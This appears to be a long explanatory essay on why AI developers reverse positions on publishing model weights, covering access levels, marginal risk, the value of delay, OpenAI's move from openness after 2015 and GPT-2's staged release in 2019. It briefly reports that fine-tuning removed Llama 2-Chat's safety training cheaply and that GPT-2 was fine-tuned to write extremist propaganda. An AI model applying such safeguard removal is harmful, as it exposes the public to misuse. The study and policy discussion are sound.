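# Why AI researchers reverse their positions on releasing model weights

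## What releasing weights means, and how to recognise a change of position

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download. Since 2015 AI researchers, laboratories and companies have disagreed about which is right, and several have changed their position, some more than once. For example, OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI to which over 100 experts contributed.

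Whether a change of position was reasonable depends on what a release allows other people to do, how strong the arguments are on each side, and what the researcher had learned since taking the earlier position.

### What a downloaded copy allows

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people use the model through the developer's products or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's machines and receive the answers.

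A developer that offers a model only through an API keeps control of it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, look for suspicious activity, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. None of this works on a copy someone else has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can run it on a private machine, compress it for cheaper hardware, merge it with other models, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass the result on.

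The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as fluency in a minority language, or remove a safeguard, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they set its limits and can withdraw it. In distillation, someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first. This requires only the first model's answers, so a customer who asks enough questions can capture part of the weights' value even if the developer never releases them.

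A release is permanent because copies multiply outside the developer's reach. Bengio and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish open-weight models, can take a model down, and that this stops many casual users. But anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere, and no government order can switch those copies off. The developer of a closed model can cut off access for everyone and later restore it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both for all customers, and it had done so by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Zafar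 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access was back less than three weeks later.

### From closed to fully open

There are several options between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. The table follows the seven-level scale, with a different example in the last row.

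| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
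| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study the training as well, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (AI2) |

Solaiman's scale includes staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions first and watches for harm before releasing more. A developer doing this moves along the scale over time, which can look as if it is changing its mind.

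The label "open source" causes more confusion. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its weights, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer may hold back data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must describe them in detail. According to the Initiative's answers to questions on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers checked existing models against the definition and found that OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Companies and journalists had routinely described models like Llama 2 and Mixtral as open source. James Landay of Stanford's institute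 for human-centred AI (HAI) uses the term "open distribution" for publishing weights without the data behind them in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

### The arguments on each side

The argument scientists make most readily for releasing weights is that it allows independent research. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that research on closed models is also hard to repeat because companies retire them. They add that weights alone are not enough for some questions, such as tracing a bias to its source, which also requires the training data.

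Competition is a second reason. A firm that cannot afford to train a large model can build on a published one, and its customers depend less on a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues think the effect probably has limits, because developers of open-weight models generally do not receive the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. Users also gain control. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, and a business can keep using a version it has tested after the developer has moved to a newer one.

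The argument from power is that publishing weights spreads control of a model over many more people and countries. The developer of a closed model decides for everyone what it may do, what it costs and who can buy access. Landay cites the June 2026 order as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip.

Critics of release argue first that users can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the altered versions in circulation. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Larger models are harder and more expensive to misuse, however. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation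 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing and skill that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Critics also object that nobody monitors a downloaded model. The developer cannot see a pattern of abuse, trace an incident to a user or make people install a correction. Finally, they point out that a release cannot be undone, so any mistake about the other two points is permanent.

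Both sides' arguments follow from the developer's loss of control over the released copy. Because no one needs the developer's permission, a researcher can examine the model and a criminal can remove its safeguards. Few participants therefore deny the other side's arguments outright. They disagree about how large the benefits and harms are, and mostly about how much harm a particular release would add.

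### Marginal risk

The term "marginal risk" and its usual definition come from Kapoor and colleagues. It is the extent to which an open-weight model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. If a search engine explains how to write a fraudulent email as well as a model does, the model's marginal risk for that task is close to zero, even though the email could do harm. They examined seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly established the marginal risk in most of them. One way to estimate marginal risk is to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available to them.

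Whether the risk added by a release seems acceptable depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers have no common baseline, and that one which moves with each new model can hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive releases increases the existing risk by 5%, each increase looks tolerable, but total risk rises by 63%. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects any policy that lets a developer justify an open-weight release by comparing it only with the developer's previous one.

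When a competitor publishes a strong model, the marginal risk of publishing a similar one falls immediately, although the world is no safer. A laboratory can then change its policy and correctly cite a lower marginal risk, without having learned anything about how dangerous such models are.

### Why irreversibility favours delay

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, mostly about forests and wetlands. Their central result also applies to releasing weights, as a small example shows. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, and that there is a 4% chance the model is dangerous, in which case it does harm of 200. The expected harm is 0.04 × 200 = 8, so releasing now is worth 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 0 for never releasing.

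Now suppose that the developer can wait. Waiting reduces the benefit by 2 but reveals whether the model is dangerous. In 96% of cases the model proves safe, and the developer releases it and gains 8. In the other 4% the developer withholds it and gains nothing. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore 0.96 × 8 = 7.68, almost four times that of immediate release. The difference of 5.68 is the increase in expected benefit from keeping the choice open. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, calls this increase the quasi-option value.

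The result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If the developer could recall a dangerous model after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, immediate release would be worth about 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, more than waiting. If waiting taught the developer nothing, delay would only waste 2 of the benefit. Otherwise, the value of waiting depends on how good the test is. With a test that raises no false alarms but catches a real danger only half the time, waiting is worth 3.84. Immediate release becomes the better choice once the test catches fewer than about 26% of real dangers.

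Irreversibility also does not rule out release. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, write that developing a natural resource at once can be the best choice even when development is irreversible and better information may come later. In the example, if the chance of danger is 1% instead of 4%, releasing now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.92. Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information that arrives with time or research from information that comes only from the act itself. The case for releasing something is stronger when people can learn about a danger only by doing so. Staged release is a natural response if the developer can learn something about the large version from the small one.

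This calculation leaves out what other developers do. If a rival publishes an equivalent model during the wait, the world receives the delayed benefit of 8 and the expected harm of 8 whatever the cautious developer decides. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of such a release is below about 74%.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops this objection in a mathematical model. Withholding weights delays only those who have no other route to the capability, and a well-funded attacker may have several, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release. If attackers find substitutes faster than the people who defend software and networks, restriction gives the attackers a head start. If defenders find substitutes faster, release helps attackers more. In one example of this, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Casual wrongdoers,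 who would never have found a substitute, gain almost the whole capability from a release.

Commey compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widens the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rises to 32.3%. A reasonable person could therefore favour any of the four policies, depending on their guesses about attackers and defenders.

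The simple sum also measures value to society as a whole, but the developer makes the decision. A company that collected the entire benefit but bore only a tenth of the harm would value immediate release at 9.2 and would not wait. It could share its critics' beliefs about the danger and still reach the opposite decision.

### Recognising a change of position

A reversal is a documented change in what an actor says or does about releasing weights, in either direction. To explain one, it helps to ask what the actor said, what it did, what evidence was new, and what it stood to gain.

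The first two questions need separate answers because what an actor says about openness and what it releases often change at different times. A company may praise openness for years after it starts offering its best models only through an API, so the table above is a better measure of its position than the language it uses. Moves toward and away from release also leave different evidence. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. An actor that turns against release can therefore withhold only its later models, while its old ones continue to circulate.

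The actor must have received new evidence between taking the old position and the new one, and that evidence must be more likely if the new position is right than if the old one is. Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move a belief. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that a kind of model is dangerous, then see a test result that is twice as likely if the danger is real. At that 10% rate, 100 out of 1,000 such models would be dangerous. If the result appears for 60% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones, it appears for 60 dangerous models and 270 safe ones. The chance of danger, given the result, is therefore 60 out of 330, or about 18%.

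Evidence of this strength should nearly double a person's small estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, but they should still think it is probably safe. Four independent results of the same kind would raise that estimate above 50%. Someone who goes from being confident that the model is safe to being confident that it is dangerous after a single ambiguous test has overreacted or had other reasons.

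However, a small change in belief can reverse a developer's policy. In the delay example, waiting becomes the better choice when the estimated danger exceeds roughly 1%. A developer whose estimate rose from 0.8% to 1.6% because of one test should therefore switch from releasing at once to waiting.

A person or organisation that stood to gain from a change of position may still have been sincere, since people can profit from a belief that is also true. When evidence and interest both favoured the new position, it is hard to tell which caused the change. Cases where they favoured different positions are more instructive.

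The answers together help to separate three things that look alike from outside. The first is a changed belief, where someone's estimate of the danger or the benefit has changed. The second is a changed circumstance, where the estimate is the same but a rival has published an equivalent model, money has run short, or a government has issued an order. The third is a plan carried out, as when a developer announces a staged release, finds no serious misuse and publishes the full model on schedule. This is not a change of position, although newspapers may report it as one. A release counts as planned if the developer stated the later steps, and the conditions for taking them, before it took the first.

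## OpenAI's retreat from openness, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish their work. In March 2023 it was selling access to GPT-4, a language model whose size it would not disclose, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told a reporter that the earlier approach had been a mistake. However, emails that OpenAI released during a lawsuit show that in January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever already expected the laboratory to become less open.

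### The promise of December 2015

The laboratory's co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sutskever left Google to direct the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) said in its launch announcement that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that the laboratory could concentrate on benefiting humanity because it did not need to earn a return.

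The announcement committed OpenAI to less than the name suggests. It encouraged publication but mentioned neither open source nor weights, so OpenAI could still hold back a particular result. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported a stronger commitment on the day of the launch, that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. The certificate of incorporation, the legal document that set out the nonprofit's purpose, also went further than the announcement by providing that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit when applicable.

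OpenAI has changed the wording of its 2015 launch announcement. In the version now on its website, the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the phrase ends with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words a day later. It is unclear when or why OpenAI dropped "safely". The original wording would serve the company better today because it shows that the founders publicly named safety as a limit on distribution.

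At first, OpenAI acted as it had announced. In April 2016 it released Gym, a software toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in its own research.

### What the founders wrote to each other

The founders had discussed limits on openness before the launch. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

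On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message from someone who thought open-sourcing AI could be dangerous and recommended an essay on the subject. Sutskever replied the same morning. He summarised the essay as arguing that if AI improves very suddenly past a certain point (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, someone unscrupulous with enough computers could use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI.

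In a message to Musk that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said that "Open" in OpenAI's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended the quotation there, with an ellipsis. VentureBeat printed the rest of the sentence from the copies of the emails that OpenAI had posted. Sutskever had added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. The omitted words show that, in this email at least, he defended openness as a way to hire people.

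The leaders made some of their reservations public. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the reply. The next month Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI would write a lot of open-source code but would also have work it was not ready to release. A careful reader in 2016 could therefore have known that the promise of openness had exceptions, although the promise received far more attention.

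### Publishing less, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI formalized the exception in its Charter in April 2018. The Charter sets out how OpenAI would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Altman had sent a draft containing this clause to Musk, who had left the board in February, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

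The Charter gives only safety and security as reasons to publish less, but OpenAI's leaders had recently heard a commercial reason too. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He argued that continuing to publish might help Google for free, because Google could copy each advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was exactly right.

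OpenAI's retreat from openness extended to model weights with GPT-3. OpenAI had initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2 but published it in November 2019. In June 2020, it offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large, only through an API. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused an API. OpenAI still published a long paper giving GPT-3's size, design and sources of training data, which another laboratory with enough money could use to try to reproduce the model.

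OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its most capable language models, which were also becoming its main product, but it still released the weights of some other models. In 2022, for example, it released those of Whisper, a model that transcribes speech.

OpenAI withheld both GPT-4's weights and a full description of how it was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method or dataset construction. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. On how GPT-4 was built, it disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback.

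OpenAI withheld training details even from a graph of results in its GPT-4 report. The company had used models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing to predict how well GPT-4 would guess the next word in OpenAI's own code. The graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives the computing for each model only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much OpenAI used.

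OpenAI published both a long account of GPT-4's risks and the software it used to test the model, consistent with the Charter's forecast about safety research. It also planned to share technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### What Sutskever said in 2023

The Verge published Vincent's interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's launch. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that anyone who believed AI would one day be "extremely, unbelievably potent" should see that open-sourcing it made no sense. He predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

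Sutskever's answer does not fully explain why he changed his mind. He had given Musk much the same reason seven years earlier, and he cited no discovery made between 2016 and 2023. The founders had also accepted the premise from the start, writing in the launch announcement that human-level AI could do society enormous damage. His short answer could mean that OpenAI had been wrong to present openness as a principle, or that it had been wrong about how long it could remain open.

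He was more specific about why OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4. He told Vincent that building the model had taken nearly the whole company a very long time, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable. He regarded training data as a form of technology and kept it secret for the same reason as the model's size. He conceded to OpenAI's critics that everyone would learn more about such models if more people studied them.

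Sutskever repeated this ranking six weeks later in a public conversation, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). The interviewer asked whether safety had driven the closure or OpenAI had needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that the capability of current models was "still not that high" and that the field was "in the competitive phase", and said safety would become the main reason later.

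In the same conversation he said that open-sourcing less capable models was "a great thing", partly because it prevented a few companies from controlling the technology, but that at some level of capability it would become "obviously irresponsible". He gave the example of a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including the paperwork, the rent and the hiring of technicians.

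Sutskever's answers deserve some weight because they were unflattering. OpenAI had been accused of abandoning its ideals and would have looked better if it had acted for safety, but he declined to say that it had. His answers also make it harder to treat the closure of GPT-4 as the 2016 plan carried out. In 2016 he expected OpenAI to become less open because powerful AI was approaching, but by his own account, models were not yet capable enough for that to be the deciding reason when OpenAI closed GPT-4.

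### What the lawsuit added

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024. He claimed that the company's relationship with Microsoft had undermined an original mission of creating open-source technology (Metz, 2024), and his complaint described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing the 2016 email to show that Musk had accepted a move away from openness.

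A later version of the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI had been a charity for the "safe, open development of artificial intelligence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In his closing argument, he said Altman and Brockman had failed to open-source their technology as the founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

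On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. The court did not decide whether he was right. Musk said he would appeal.

The most relevant new evidence came during OpenAI's closing argument, when the jury heard that the company had publicly amended its certificate of incorporation in 2022 to remove the open-source purpose. According to KTVU, Altman explained that OpenAI was not open source because it did not want to speed up its competitors' progress. This is a reporter's summary of a long day in court, so his exact words may have been different. If it is accurate, Altman and Sutskever gave the same main reason for closure, and OpenAI had recognised by 2022 that its practice no longer fitted its founding document.

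KTVU reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whether the organisation had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, he testified "No". Taken literally, this is false, since OpenAI open-sourced Gym nearly two years before Musk left, but Brockman may have understood "technology" more narrowly.

Musk testified that he had given his money, time and reputation because OpenAI was to be a nonprofit with an open-source mission. In his replies to Sutskever in 2016 and Altman in 2018, he did not object to their proposals for less openness. Brockman testified that Musk said when he left that he would have to develop AI at Tesla in secret.

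Each side had much to gain from its version of events. Musk owned a competing company, xAI, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The old emails are better evidence than the testimony because they predate the dispute. But the released emails are only a selection, and many passages are blacked out.

### Foresight, money and recruitment

Altman proposed a limit on dangerous releases in November 2015, and Sutskever set out his reasoning two months later. OpenAI had no product then, and according to its 2024 post, its leaders did not conclude that they needed billions of dollars until early 2017. The emails therefore rule out the most cynical account, in which OpenAI invented its safety argument to excuse a search for profit.

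However, this foresight was too vague to test as a plan. Nobody wrote down how capable a model would have to be before OpenAI withheld it, or what experiment would show that it was dangerous. AI gets closer every year, so "less open as AI gets closer" could justify closing at almost any date.

OpenAI's need for money better explains the timing of its retreat from openness. By its own figures, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far below the $1 billion it had announced. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk that month, OpenAI would concentrate on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to put off deciding how to make money until it had built safe AGI. Microsoft then invested $1 billion, and The Fletcher School reports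 that its total investment had grown to more than $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI launched a commercial product, the GPT-3 API, only 15 months after the draft.

A company that has to repay investors has a strong reason to keep its weights private. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 to run per batch of requests. If the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model for slightly more than $1 per batch, because it did not pay for the training. The developer must roughly match that price and recovers little of its $100 million. The loss grows with the cost of training, so publishing large models may be very expensive even for a laboratory that publishes small ones cheaply.

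OpenAI's 2024 post gives the cost of computing as the reason for creating a for-profit company, and argues separately that the mission never required OpenAI to open-source AGI. The post does not connect the two points. Sutskever's remarks in 2023 and the explanation KTVU attributes to Altman do connect them, since both men mentioned competitors.

Recruitment helps explain why OpenAI made its promise so prominent. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Google and Facebook were bidding for the same researchers. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding member, said he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value. OpenAI initially offered its founding researchers salaries of $175,000 and added $100,000 the day after the launch. Although it could not match the largest offers, it could give researchers freedom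 to publish.

Openness presumably became less valuable for hiring once OpenAI could pay well and let researchers work on some of the most capable models in the world. No published email shows its leaders reasoning this way, so this part of the explanation is a guess. They still valued the reputation that openness brought. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and told Musk that OpenAI could keep it only if other researchers saw the lab as a provider of public goods.

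Whether OpenAI reversed its position depends on which position one means. Its leaders expected from the start to withhold AI that they considered dangerous, and they did not change their minds about that. But they published GPT-2's weights in 2019 and withheld GPT-3's in 2020, and their reasons for withholding models also changed. In 2015 they told the public that OpenAI could put humanity first because it did not need to make money. In 2023 its chief scientist said that competition was the main reason for keeping GPT-4 secret.

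## GPT-2, withheld and then released in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs in a row, and declined to publish its weights because people might misuse them. Over the following months OpenAI released smaller versions, looked for misuse and asked outside researchers to study the risks. It published the withheld weights on 5 November (Synced, 2019). The case is useful because OpenAI wrote down its fears before releasing the model and reported its findings afterwards.

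### The February announcement

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It did much worse on technical subjects and sometimes made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

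OpenAI said people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or produce spam and phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It therefore withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, with the code to generate text from it.

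OpenAI's announcement was more tentative than the headlines, which described a program too dangerous to make public. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first. It also wanted to give the field time to discuss when researchers should hold back results, as biologists and computer security experts were already doing.

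### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the two larger versions and published sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
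| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" for GPT-2 in May. It explained that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. Before deciding, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others would publish equivalent models, what uses it had observed or experts could infer, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

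In November OpenAI said it had continued with its "original staged release plan", but its February announcement contained no such plan, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In August, when three of the four versions were public, OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It never said how much misuse, or what research result, would have stopped the release.

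OpenAI was therefore only partly carrying out a plan when it released GPT-2. The last release followed a schedule that OpenAI had announced beforehand, but OpenAI developed that schedule after deciding to withhold the full model. It could have kept the full model private without breaking any promise.

### What the research found

OpenAI worked with four research groups. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined its use by extremists. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

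At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people GPT-2 articles and real New York Times articles. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had picked the GPT-2 articles from many samples, so the result measures how convincing the model's output is after human selection rather than on average. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that this and similar research had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

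In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from each model size out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

This is an early example of reasoning from marginal risk, and its weakness is that the baseline moves with each release. Credibility rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million-parameter version and the full model, but about three-quarters of that rise came with a version OpenAI had already published. The survey also did not measure how much work each version saved a propagandist. A larger model's best articles might be only slightly more believable, but it might produce far fewer useless drafts, which would matter to someone who wanted thousands of articles.

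The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This proved the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group was doing it or would gain much from it. Extremists already write their own propaganda, and the researchers did not show that a shortage of text was holding them back. Detection software was not very accurate at identifying the synthetic propaganda, but it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

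OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages used to train GPT-2. The detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI did not think this was enough for a platform to rely on. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

If 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website come from a model, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine posts will catch 95 of the model's posts but also flag 4,995 written by people. Fewer than 2% of the posts it flags will be the model's. At 99.9% accuracy, about half will be, and at 99.99%, about nine in ten.

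OpenAI said it published the full model partly to help researchers detect machine-written text. It had found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, but that detectors trained on such text were more accurate and robust. Researchers with the weights could generate as much of this text as they needed. OpenAI conceded that publishing its detector would also help people evade it.

OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

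### The people who built their own

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had reproduced GPT-2, but none had published a full-size version. Some developers had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face declined to release a large version, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Connor Leahy, a student who had also reproduced GPT-2, decided against publishing his model.

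Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and offered its weights to anyone. OpenAI had not published its dataset, so they rebuilt it from the description in OpenAI's paper. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, then removed duplicates and very short documents. Their model predicted the next word about as well as GPT-2 did on most test texts.

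The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it free through a programme for researchers. Neither student had worked on language models before. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and their work had shown that it wasn't. Since many others could copy it too, and the best tools for detecting synthetic text were themselves language models, they thought publishing their copy would help defenders more than attackers.

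The students had adapted their software from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news. Grover's developers had published their code, and the students reused most of its settings. This made it easier to replicate the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had withheld.

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the Grover team, defended the release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He argued first that the danger was limited for now. Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it recognised GPT-2's news articles 96% of the time without training on them. A propagandist would also need articles that kept closely to a message, and producing those still took a lot of human work.

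Zellers then pointed out that the largest Grover model had cost only $35,000 to train. A serious adversary could afford to train a bigger one and would not need to download his. Researchers, however, needed strong generators to study attacks, and could turn a generator's weights into a good detector.

Grover's developers were nevertheless more cautious than this argument suggests. They published the weights of the smaller versions but gave the largest only to research teams that applied, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers disliked the arrangement because checking applicants took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone. He suggested that the research community could instead examine a smaller model and vote on whether to release the large one.

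Zellers and OpenAI reported similar detection accuracy but drew different conclusions. He took accuracy above 90 percent as a sign that the threat was modest, while OpenAI considered it too low for practical use. Both could be right, because a detector that wrongly flags one human post in twenty is useless for screening a whole website but may help an investigator who already suspects a source and can check many of its articles.

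### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers disliked the February announcement. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on his blog *Approximately Correct* that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, and that dozens of equally strong labs might have produced it within a month or two. He could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He reported that the researcher Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought she had a point, because OpenAI had a record of promoting immature work to journalists, but he found it plausible that its staff were also worried.

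OpenAI stood to gain from attention. It was about to create its for-profit company, and the announcement ended by inviting people excited about language models to apply for jobs. This does not show that the fear was false, but it does mean that withholding the model was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it would have been for an organisation with nothing to promote.

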